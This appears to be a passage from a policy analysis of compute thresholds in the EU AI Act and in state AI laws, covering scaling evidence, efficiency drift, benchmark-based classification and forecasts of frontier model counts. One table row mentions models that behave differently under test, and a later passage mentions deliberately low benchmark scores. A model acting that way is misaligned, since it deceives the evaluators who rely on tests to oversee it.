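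The phrase "close to the most advanced models" leaves the threshold's purpose unclear. Erben and colleagues ask whether it should identify the models that first reach a new level of capability, so that regulators learn what is coming, or every model at a given level. The threshold should rise as developers train with more compute if it serves the first purpose, and fall as training becomes more efficient if it serves the second. They prefer to use it for the ten to twenty most advanced models, and recommend raising it to 10^26. The Act's comparison with the most advanced models fits that purpose better. A register has to include the assumed purpose, because the same evidence can matter more under one than the other. If a developer matched last year's best model with a tenth of the compute, that would be a much more serious problem for a rule about fixed capability than for one about the current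 leaders.

The measurability claim is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because estimates of compute are approximate. Providers can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of the chips' capacity that training used, or they can work from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For example, ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, might run for 30 days. At 40 percent of capacity they would perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, enough to put the model above the threshold, but at 35 percent the total would be about 9.1 × 10^24, which is below it. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both kinds of estimate, and suggest that rules might allow a margin of error. Recital 111 counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as the main training run, but no standard method exists for adding these up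 across different kinds of model.

How long the figure must remain suitable depends on how often it is reviewed. Article 51(3), in the text published by the European Commission, requires the Commission to amend the figure "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no interval for checking it. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year. They put the growth in compute for notable models at four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, compute would roughly double between reviews, and would grow 16 to 25 times if nobody checked the figure for two years.

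The link from capability to risk is also partly true by definition. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, in the wording given by artificialintelligenceact.eu. If a much weaker model caused widespread harm, the harm would fall outside the definition and so would not contradict it, but it would be a reason to ask whether the definition still served its purpose. The Commission can partly fill this gap by designating a model for its impact as well as its capabilities.

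### A register of eight premises

Applying the same steps to the other main provisions of the EU and state laws produces the register below. The last column distinguishes what lawmakers wrote from what a reader has to infer.

| Premise | Provisions that depend on it | How it could fail | Does the law state it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute separates the most capable models from the rest | EU presumption at 10^25; state definitions at 10^26 | Developers get more capability from less compute, or many ordinary models pass the threshold | Partly, in Recital 111 |
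| Few developers can train frontier models | State duties on frontier developers; the Commission's model-by-model procedures | Costs fall and dozens of companies pass the threshold | Partly, in California's findings |
| Developers keep control of their models' weights | EU duties to reduce risk; state rules on securing unreleased weights | A leading developer publishes its weights, or someone steals them | Partly, in Recital 112, which warns that compliance may be harder after an open-source release |
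| Revenue above $500 million marks a well-resourced developer | Fuller duties in the three states | Investors or a government pay for a developer that sells little | As an aim, in California |
| Developers know before training ends that the law will cover them | EU notification; state definitions, which count compute a developer "intends to use" in California and New York | Developers add training in stages, with no fixed end | Yes, in Recital 112 |
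| Risk arises mainly at or after release | State transparency reports; the EU definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes research models not yet on the market | Use inside a company causes serious harm | No |
| Tests reveal what a model can do | EU classification by benchmarks; developers' risk assessments | A model behaves differently under test, or users find abilities that testers missed | No; lawmakers expressed some doubt in Recital 111 |
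| The technology changes slowly enough for yearly review | California's advice on definitions; developers' reviews of their safety frameworks | A new training method spreads between reviews | No |

All eight premises are vulnerable in Leveson's sense, so they have to be ranked by the severity of a failure. The premises about compute and the number of developers matter most because they determine who has any duties. If compute fails to identify a dangerous model, that model could be outside the state laws altogether, whereas a failure of the premise about yearly review would leave the rules out of date for a while.

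Erben and colleagues show what a detailed entry for the premise about advance knowledge could look like. They divide the development of a model into stages and estimate what its developer knows at each. Three to twelve months before training, when the developer plans its infrastructure, it is very uncertain how much compute it will use. It can estimate the total with high confidence when it commits resources to the main run, between a few days and two weeks before the run starts. They recommend notifying the Commission at that stage, and state that this recommendation rests on "the premise of discrete training runs". They also describe what would undermine that premise, such as a developer updating one model continuously, so that its compute builds up with no clear beginning or end. An indicator could record how many of the models notified each year came from a single planned run.

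New York adopted the premise that revenue indicates a developer's resources only when it amended its act. The governor signed the amendment, which replaced the spending test with a revenue test, on 27 March 2026, about three months after signing the original act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The two tests can classify the same company differently. A start-up that spent $1 billion of its investors' money on compute and earned $50 million from customers would be large under the old test but not under the new one. The findings in the amending bill do not explain why revenue is a better sign of resources than spending.

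Lawmakers have already prepared for some premises to fail. California requires large developers to send it summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This guards against risk that arises before release, but it relies on the revenue premise, because frontier developers below the revenue threshold are exempt. The premise about the number of developers is less protected. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful. These projections count models, and one company may have several.

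A register for a single law would contain more premises. In Illinois, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which assumes that enough people with the technical expertise and no financial ties to the companies will be available by then. In the EU, the AI Act divides responsibility among those who provide a model, build a system on it or use the system. Meyers and colleagues, whose paper was supported by Amazon and Microsoft among others, argue that this division no longer matches an industry in which one product may combine several models and services. The industry funding is a reason to treat their recommendations with some care, but others can check how many products combine several models.

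### Votes and lawsuits

Legislators may have good reason not to write down a law's premises, because vague wording helps a bill pass. A legislator who wants to watch a few leading companies and another who wants to cover every dangerous model can both vote for a threshold of 10^26, as long as they don't have to agree on its purpose.

The findings in the three state laws offer a little evidence for this. New York's bill has no counterpart to six of California's findings. Three of the omissions are easy to explain, because two of the findings concern a California working group and its report, and one concerns protections for whistleblowers, which New York's law lacks. The other three findings, two on the frontier and one on balancing the technology's benefits against its risks, all bear on how narrowly to regulate. One would expect these three omissions if legislators avoided committing themselves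 on scope, but a hurried drafter might also have made them.

Illinois's act, which contains no findings, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The bill had sponsors from both parties, so the margins do not show that leaving out findings won votes. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, did begin with a section of findings and purpose. Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, would have directed a state department to review the definitions and recommend updates. It went back to committee the day after the Senate passed SB 315, perhaps only because SB 315 had taken its place. California enacted a law that states an aim for each definition and includes a warning that the legislature may need to widen it.

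Monitoring is still possible even if the objection is right about politics. An agency, a legislature's research staff or an outside group can write the register after the vote, as Ansari did in part for the EU threshold. They would have to infer the law's purpose, and some who voted for the law might disagree with them. Where a law has two plausible purposes, the register can list the premises of each, as with the two readings of Article 51(2).

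The other worry is litigation. If a government writes that at least half of the models above a threshold should be close to the frontier, a company could sue when the share falls to 49 percent. How much it could gain depends on how courts treat facts that change after a law passes. But leaving the premise unwritten does not remove the risk, because a company can also challenge a figure that nobody has explained. A government that can produce last year's check on the figure is probably better able to defend it.

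The AI Act already lets a provider contest how the premise applies to its own model, but the threshold stays in force for other models. A provider whose model is above the threshold must base its arguments on that model's specific characteristics, and the model stays in the class if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient. If the Commission itself designated the model, the provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment and must then give new reasons.

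Careful drafting reduces the exposure further. Lawmakers called compute one approximation among several, so a single misclassified model does not prove them wrong. But no evidence can contradict a premise with enough qualifications, which makes it useless for monitoring. A government could avoid this by keeping the general statement in the law and putting the numerical limits in a separate monitoring plan. Under that plan, a breach of a limit would lead to a review, and companies' duties would continue in the meantime.

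## The premise that risk tracks training compute

Compute thresholds rest on the reasoning that more training compute lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting the text it learns from), that lower loss usually goes with greater capability, and that greater capability usually goes with more risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that none of these links is perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but they still defend thresholds.

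The link between compute and loss has the best evidence. Researchers have repeatedly found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, with each tenfold increase removing about the same proportion of the error that training can remove. They call these patterns scaling laws, but the patterns were observed in past models and could stop holding if developers changed how they build models.

Compute also predicts test scores, though less exactly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten answer choices per question. After adjustment for each model's developer and release date, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50 percent correct to about 69 percent.

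The other reason for choosing compute is that developers can estimate it in advance, which lets regulators require precautions during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. Cheaper chips do not weaken the premise that risk tracks training compute, because they do not change how capable a model 10^25 operations can produce. They do let more companies afford that many operations, which matters for the premise about the number of developers.

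### A filter or a measure of risk

Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold only needs to identify the models that deserve a closer look. Most AI models are far too weak to cause large-scale harm, and a compute threshold excludes them at almost no cost. Developers and regulators can then test the few that remain and base lasting safety requirements on the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks first whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a fuller risk assessment only if it does. Heim and Koessler add that cruder measures should carry cheaper and more provisional duties.

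Most duties in the AI laws meet that condition, because notifying an authority, testing a model and reporting incidents mainly serve to gather information. The EU duty to reduce systemic risk goes further. Heim and Koessler propose that the Act's codes of practice vary that duty according to test results.

Their defence covers false alarms better than misses. A later test can clear a model that the threshold caught needlessly, but nobody has to test a model that the threshold missed. Designation can correct this in the EU, if the Commission learns of the model, but not in the three American states.

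In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) concludes that compute thresholds as governments currently use them are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She adds that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Some harms also grow with model size far below either threshold. For example, larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more of the data they might leak.

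Part of her evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 percent as many parameters, or weights. But a small model can still use a lot of compute if it trains on more text, and developers increasingly train models this way. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that models shrink by about 42 percent a year relative to the size that scaling laws recommend for their compute. Comparisons of size are therefore weaker evidence about compute than they seem.

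Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explained only 32 percent of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45 percent among those from ten major developers. Even after accounting for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. Hooker is right that compute is a poor guide to how well a given model will do, and Heim and Koessler are right that it helps identify the leading models. The frontier result is less secure for newer models, because the data end in March 2025 and the compute figures are based only on model size and the amount of training text.

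The two sides are closer on remedies. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and an index that combines several measures of performance. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update thresholds and add other measures, but would keep compute as the first test because it is available early. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, raises the separate objection that a threshold based on one measure departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how companies build their products.

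### What weakens the link

When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 article by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. More compute at this stage consistently produced more capable models. Since then, four trends have made total training compute a poorer guide to a model's capability.

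The oldest problem with this premise is that developers find better algorithms and data, which let them reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the equivalent of almost two years of progress in the field, and a better balance between model size and training data with another 8 to 16 months. More recent gains may come more from data, which developers now filter heavily and often generate with other models.

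Developers also use reinforcement learning after pre-training, in which a model attempts problems and whatever led to correct answers is reinforced. OpenAI's o1, probably built on GPT-4o, scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, o1 scored 95 percent and GPT-4o scored 50 percent. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and Epoch AI and its co-writers judge that the same amount of further pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering.

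In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, since later fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much. That advice is now outdated, because by 2025 the compute that developers used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. The EU counts compute from all stages of training, which avoids that omission, but it gives every operation the same weight. Two models with the same total can therefore differ greatly in capability if one had much more reasoning training.

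In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Regulators typically count only the compute used to train the student, even though the teacher's training largely determines what the student can learn. Distillation mainly adds capable models below the threshold. It weakens the premise less at the frontier, because somebody has to train the teacher first, usually with a great deal of compute.

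Finally, a model can use more compute when it answers. Ruiloba Portilla found that a model trained with 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens (pieces of text) to reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, while one trained with 10^25 needed 111,300. Generating 14 times as much text made up for having a tenth of the training compute. He gives the exchange as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, which does not match these figures. The gains from generating more text level off, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token limit. He concludes that training compute still limits what a model can do. He wrote the paper on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement based on compute thresholds, but he also reports evidence against them. For example, reasoning that takes one model little compute can supply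 training data for a better model of the same size.

Tools have a similar effect, since a model with access to web search or a programming environment can do more with no extra training. A developer could also use any of these methods to stay below a threshold on purpose.

### How fast a fixed threshold drifts

A simple formula shows what this progress does to a threshold. Suppose that a capability now takes C0 operations to reach, and that the requirement halves every h months. After t months it will be:

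C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If the halving time is rounded to 8 months, a capability that took 10^25 operations would take 10^25 × 2^(−24/8), or 1.25 × 10^24, two years later. A threshold of 10^25 would then be eight times too high to catch every model with that capability.

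Newer estimates put the rate of reduction higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. An annual reduction by a factor of r gives a halving time of 12 ÷ log2(r) months, so his best guess implies an h of about 3.6 months.

| Estimate | h, in months | Compute needed after 12 months | Compute needed after 24 months |
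|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | 8 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| 2026, slow end (2× a year) | 12 | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 2026, best guess (10× a year) | 3.6 | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 2026, fast end (50× a year) | 2.1 | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 |

The two-year figures from Ho's interval differ by a factor of 625, so a regulator can't use the formula to set the next threshold. The fast end is also hard to believe over two years, because it would mean reaching the capability of a 10^25 model with 4 × 10^21 operations, the amount used to train GPT-2 in 2019 according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*. But even at the slow end, a quarter of the original compute would be enough after two years, so a regulator can know that a threshold set in 2023 needs checking without knowing h precisely.

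Other recent estimates vary almost as much. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a reduction of two to six times a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives 3.5 times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much faster rate, with a halving time of two months. It fits a line through the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far, which often leaves only a handful of points. Ho shows how badly this can go wrong with the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that one pair implies a reduction of 5^12, or about 240 million times.

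The formula also assumes that efficiency improves steadily, whatever the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions this. In its experiments, a modern transformer's efficiency advantage over an older design grew from about 6 times at 10^15 operations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from developers training larger models with a few good ideas. If so, h would differ between small and large developers and could lengthen if growth in compute slowed. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, a ten-millionth of the EU threshold, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds at that scale.

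The drift matters most if a threshold is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, because the threshold would then have to fall with C(t). *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that compute rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Drift matters less under the AI Act's moving standard, because models that match the leaders will mostly stay above a fixed compute threshold while the leaders keep increasing their compute, recently about fivefold a year. The threshold becomes likely to miss such models when developers advance without using more compute. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by putting more effort into post-training on a smaller model (Epoch AI's *AI software progress*).

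### Compute as a screening test

A compute threshold is like a medical screening test, which is quick and cheap but sometimes wrong. The threshold's accuracy depends on how often it gives the same result as a better test, in this case a measurement of capability.

Counting false alarms and misses requires a single scale of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds one from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). It assumes that a model with capability C scores σ(α(C − D)) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the difficulty. Fitting all the scores together lets researchers compare models that never took the same benchmark.

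The table below uses the EU threshold, with OpenAI's o1 as the standard. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, o1 scores 2.28.

| | As capable as o1 or better | Less capable than o1 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | **Correctly caught:** GPT-5 (2.65), Grok 4 (2.51); probably GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | **False alarm:** GPT-4.5 (2.09) |
| 10^25 operations or fewer | **Miss:** DeepSeek-R1 (about level with o1) | **Correctly passed over:** Mistral Small 3 |

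Some placements are inferences, because leading developers seldom publish their compute. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023, and OpenAI probably used at least half that for each of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The three 2026 models had the highest scores Epoch AI reported on its capability index in September, but the only evidence that they exceed 10^25 operations is the general growth in training compute.

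DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published enough to estimate R1's training compute. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Reasoning training added perhaps a fifth, for a total of about 4 × 10^24, well below the threshold of 10^25. By the same rule, Mistral Small 3, which has 24 billion parameters, would have needed about 69 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used.

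The examples show that a model trained with more compute can be less capable, but they are hand-picked, so they don't provide error rates. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5 and took less compute to train, so any compute threshold between the two would cover only GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

However, GPT-4.5 may be a useful false alarm. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its stronger o3 model from GPT-4.5. If so, a regulator trying to anticipate stronger models would have had good reason to examine GPT-4.5, whatever its own score. Its place in the table also depends on the test. Mertens and colleagues, who used only MMLU-Pro, ranked it as the top model of their final period.

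### Classifying models by their test scores

If compute ranks some models wrongly, regulators could measure capability directly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre explored this with a pool of 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025, and published six studies in October 2025. One is the study of compute thresholds by Erben and colleagues, including Heim. The others cover how to decide whether a model is general-purpose, when a modified model counts as new, how to identify high-impact capabilities, what safety benchmarks can contribute and how to measure a model's reach. All six studies give the experts' opinions and do not bind the Commission.

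Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, would classify models from benchmark scores in three steps:

1. Choose a varied set of benchmarks and run many models on them. Their trial used 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of the MATH test, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.
2. Combine the scores into one number with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most. In the trial this sum captured 69 percent of the variation.
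3. Choose a reference model, and treat any model that scores at least as high as having high-impact capabilities.

With each benchmark score written as a fraction, the trial produced this formula:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPT-4o, the illustrative reference model, scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four tests. That gives 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25, or about 0.98 (0.99 before rounding). By this standard, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would be a false alarm for the EU compute threshold because it scored only 0.52. DeepSeek-V3, the version of R1's base model that DeepSeek released for general use, scored 1.83 and would be a miss.

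To keep costs down, most models would take only part of the test. A model that scored below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing, and the cut-offs after that would be 40 percent on GPQA Diamond and 45 percent on MATH. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months. They used GPT-4o as the reference in February 2025, but by July they thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic.

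The ranking changed little when Hobbhahn and colleagues left out any one benchmark. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, stayed above 0.91. But a stable ranking can still contain bad measurements. DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66, third from last, because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. The method would therefore have missed DeepSeek-R1, as the compute threshold did. Hobbhahn and colleagues report this fault and warn that there may be others. Another may be the score for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. In their data it gets 73 percent on the hardest mathematics, about the same as OpenAI's o1-preview. They filled some gaps in the data with estimates, which may be the cause.

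Other limits would remain even if every measurement were sound. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum, and Hobbhahn and colleagues thought this might already have happened to HumanEval by May 2025. The choice of reference model determines how many models the rule covers, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the authority. A provider might deliberately make its model score low, though a low score would also hurt the provider's reputation. Benchmarks also measure capability, so they don't test whether more capable models pose more risk.

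The method could help find models that a compute threshold wrongly leaves out, although it cannot replace the threshold before training. An authority could run the first stage on every new general-purpose model below the threshold at little extra cost, because most providers already publish or hold an MMLU-Pro score. Any model that passed all the stages would be a candidate for designation.

### Indicators for this premise

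Three indicators would cover the main ways in which this premise could fail. As before, the limits are illustrative.

| Indicator | How to measure it | Reading that would contradict the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Share of misses | Every six months, list the models that match an up-to-date reference model and count those trained with 10^25 operations or fewer | More than one in ten, twice in a row |
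| Agreement in ranking | Rank the 20 most capable models by compute and by capability, then compare every pair | Compute puts fewer than two-thirds of the pairs in the right order |
| Pre-training's share of compute | Ask providers how much of each model's counted compute went into pre-training | None on its own; a typical share below half is a warning |

Random guessing would put half the pairs in the right order, so a result below two-thirds would mean that compute added little. Compute puts GPT-5 in the wrong order with both GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. The third indicator should give the earliest warning, because the scaling laws behind the threshold mainly describe pre-training, and pre-training's share could fall before a large group of misses appears.

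A single bad reading should lead to a closer look before anyone changes the threshold. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test a related alarm for sudden acceleration in capabilities. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but in simulations with no acceleration it went off 38 percent of the time.

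## Counting the models and developers at the frontier

Even if training compute identified exactly the right models, AI rules would depend on few developers being able to build them. The European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models individually. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

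Officials can't easily review providers all together, because each has its own models, tests and safeguards. A small group also lets lawmakers ask a lot of the leading companies and little of everyone else, as California's legislature wanted. If many more companies qualified, regulators would have to hire more people or examine each company less closely, and some duties would fall on companies that lawmakers meant to spare.

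### The size of the supervising team

Just before the new powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Other figures are slightly higher. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a September New York Times report that also put the safety unit at about 40.

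The figure of 36 is therefore about right, or perhaps a little low, for the number of people who evaluate advanced models. A second unit handles regulation and compliance. The two units employ 71 people and expect to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. They can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Even so, a report by the group Pour Demain found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

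### Four counts that people confuse

The claim that few developers are at the frontier could refer to any of four numbers. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations shows how much these numbers can differ. The first three rows below are counts from that list.

| Count | Result |
|---|---|
| Models above a fixed threshold | 33 above 10^25, of which at least 2 are above 10^26 |
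| Developers above a fixed threshold | 12 above 10^25, of which at least 2 are above 10^26 |
| Models near the largest training run, here within a factor of ten of xAI's Grok-3 | At least 6, from 5 developers |
| Developers near the top in measured capability | The list has no test scores; a later source suggests 3 |

The first number is the largest partly because old models stay in it, including GPT-4 and Inflection-2 from 2023. It also grows when the same companies release more models. OpenAI has eight models on the list, Google six and Anthropic five, which is more than half the total.

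Eight of the 33 models have no compute estimate, and all eight come from OpenAI or Google. If all eight were near the largest run, the count in the third row would rise from 6 models to 14, but the number of developers would still be five. Missing data can therefore badly distort a count of models without changing the count of developers.

The figure of three comes from the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which describes the frontier as a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026). This judgement dates from October 2026, over a year after the list. A proper count would need a margin. For example, it could include all developers whose best model is within a set number of points of the record on Epoch AI's capability index, which Claude Fable 5.2 set at 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell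 and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). Such a count can also include developers that a compute threshold excludes. DeepSeek had a model about level with OpenAI's o1 in early 2025, but it is not among the 12 developers above 10^25.

### How Epoch AI finds the models

To build the list, Epoch AI looked at recent releases from leading labs, the top scores on benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded language models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It exhaustively reviewed releases from seven companies with enough hardware for very large training runs, and briefly reviewed those from other known developers. To find models from lesser-known developers, it searched for any that scored at least as high as the weakest model known to be above the threshold.

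When a developer has published enough information, researchers calculate a model's compute directly. Otherwise, they usually estimate it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute is known, then find the compute on that curve that matches the model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro both have estimates of 1.6 × 10^25, so if both are too high by the average factor, neither model belongs on the list. Estimates made this way also can't be used to test whether compute tracks capability, because the method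 relies on that assumption.

Epoch AI treats reasoning models differently because part of their scores comes from thinking for longer. It relies instead on the model each was probably built on and the hardware its developer had. It names 22 more models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be, so the true total in mid-2025 could have been as high as 55.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's page still gave the figure of 33, but that count was nearly a year and a half old. The list includes Claude Opus 4 but not Grok 4 or GPT-5, and its notes on image generators are dated "as of mid-2025". Nobody seems to have published a newer full count. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies know how much compute each model took and could publish the figures right away. In the EU, the Commission has to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would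 provide an official count, although the law lets it protect confidential business information.

### Two forecasts of the number of models

Kumar and Manning (2025) produced a forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. They started from the total computing power available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates (3.4 and 6.3) with weights they call subjective. They assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically used about 90 percent of training compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times to get a range for each year.

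Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. It then estimated how many notable models there would be each year and how their compute would compare with that of the largest run.

| End of year | GovAI, above 10^25 | GovAI, above 10^26 | Epoch AI, above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
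| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | Not stated |

GovAI's ranges are 90 percent intervals, while Epoch AI's range comes from a pessimistic and an optimistic scenario for the industry. Epoch AI expects more than 200 models above 10^26 by the start of 2030, with a range of about 60 to 500.

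The two forecasts are close for 2026, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. The database also misses some less prominent models, so the medians are probably too low. Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their intervals, but they had built the model using data from those same years. Their figure for the end of 2024 is a somewhat better test. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 and Epoch AI had found 24, though Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to match the real one.

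Both forecasts count models, but the premise is about developers, and Epoch AI lists forecasting the number of developers as future work. Kumar and Manning's assumptions suggest that this number might depend on how much of a year's training compute the largest run uses. At most two developers can train at that scale if the run uses half of the year's compute, while 20 could in theory if it uses 5 percent. The actual share was 46 percent in 2020, the year of GPT-3, and 15 percent in 2022. Kumar and Manning gave more weight to low shares because they expected more developers to train at the largest scale in future.

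### What had happened by late 2026

Nobody can score these forecasts properly without a full count of models after mid-2025. The 33 models found by then had already reached the low end of GovAI's range for the end of that year. Two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26 operations, though the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. At least two more have passed that level since. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27, according to New York Times figures cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article.

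Four models is far below GovAI's range of 12 to 38 for the end of 2026, but four is only a minimum because leading developers rarely publish their compute. The count would reach 12 if the five labs whose chip use Epoch AI tracks had two or three models each.

The size of the largest run is easier to check, and it seems to have grown more slowly than expected. In Epoch AI's median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have grown from Grok-3's size in February 2025 to about 5 × 10^27 operations by September 2026, roughly five times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. This comparison exaggerates the shortfall because Grok-3 was unusually large for its time, with about seven times the compute of GPT-4.5. GovAI's median forecast was two models above 10^27 operations by the end of 2026, with a range of zero to five, so having none would still be within the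 forecast range. Slower growth in the largest run also doesn't rule out many models just above 10^26 operations.

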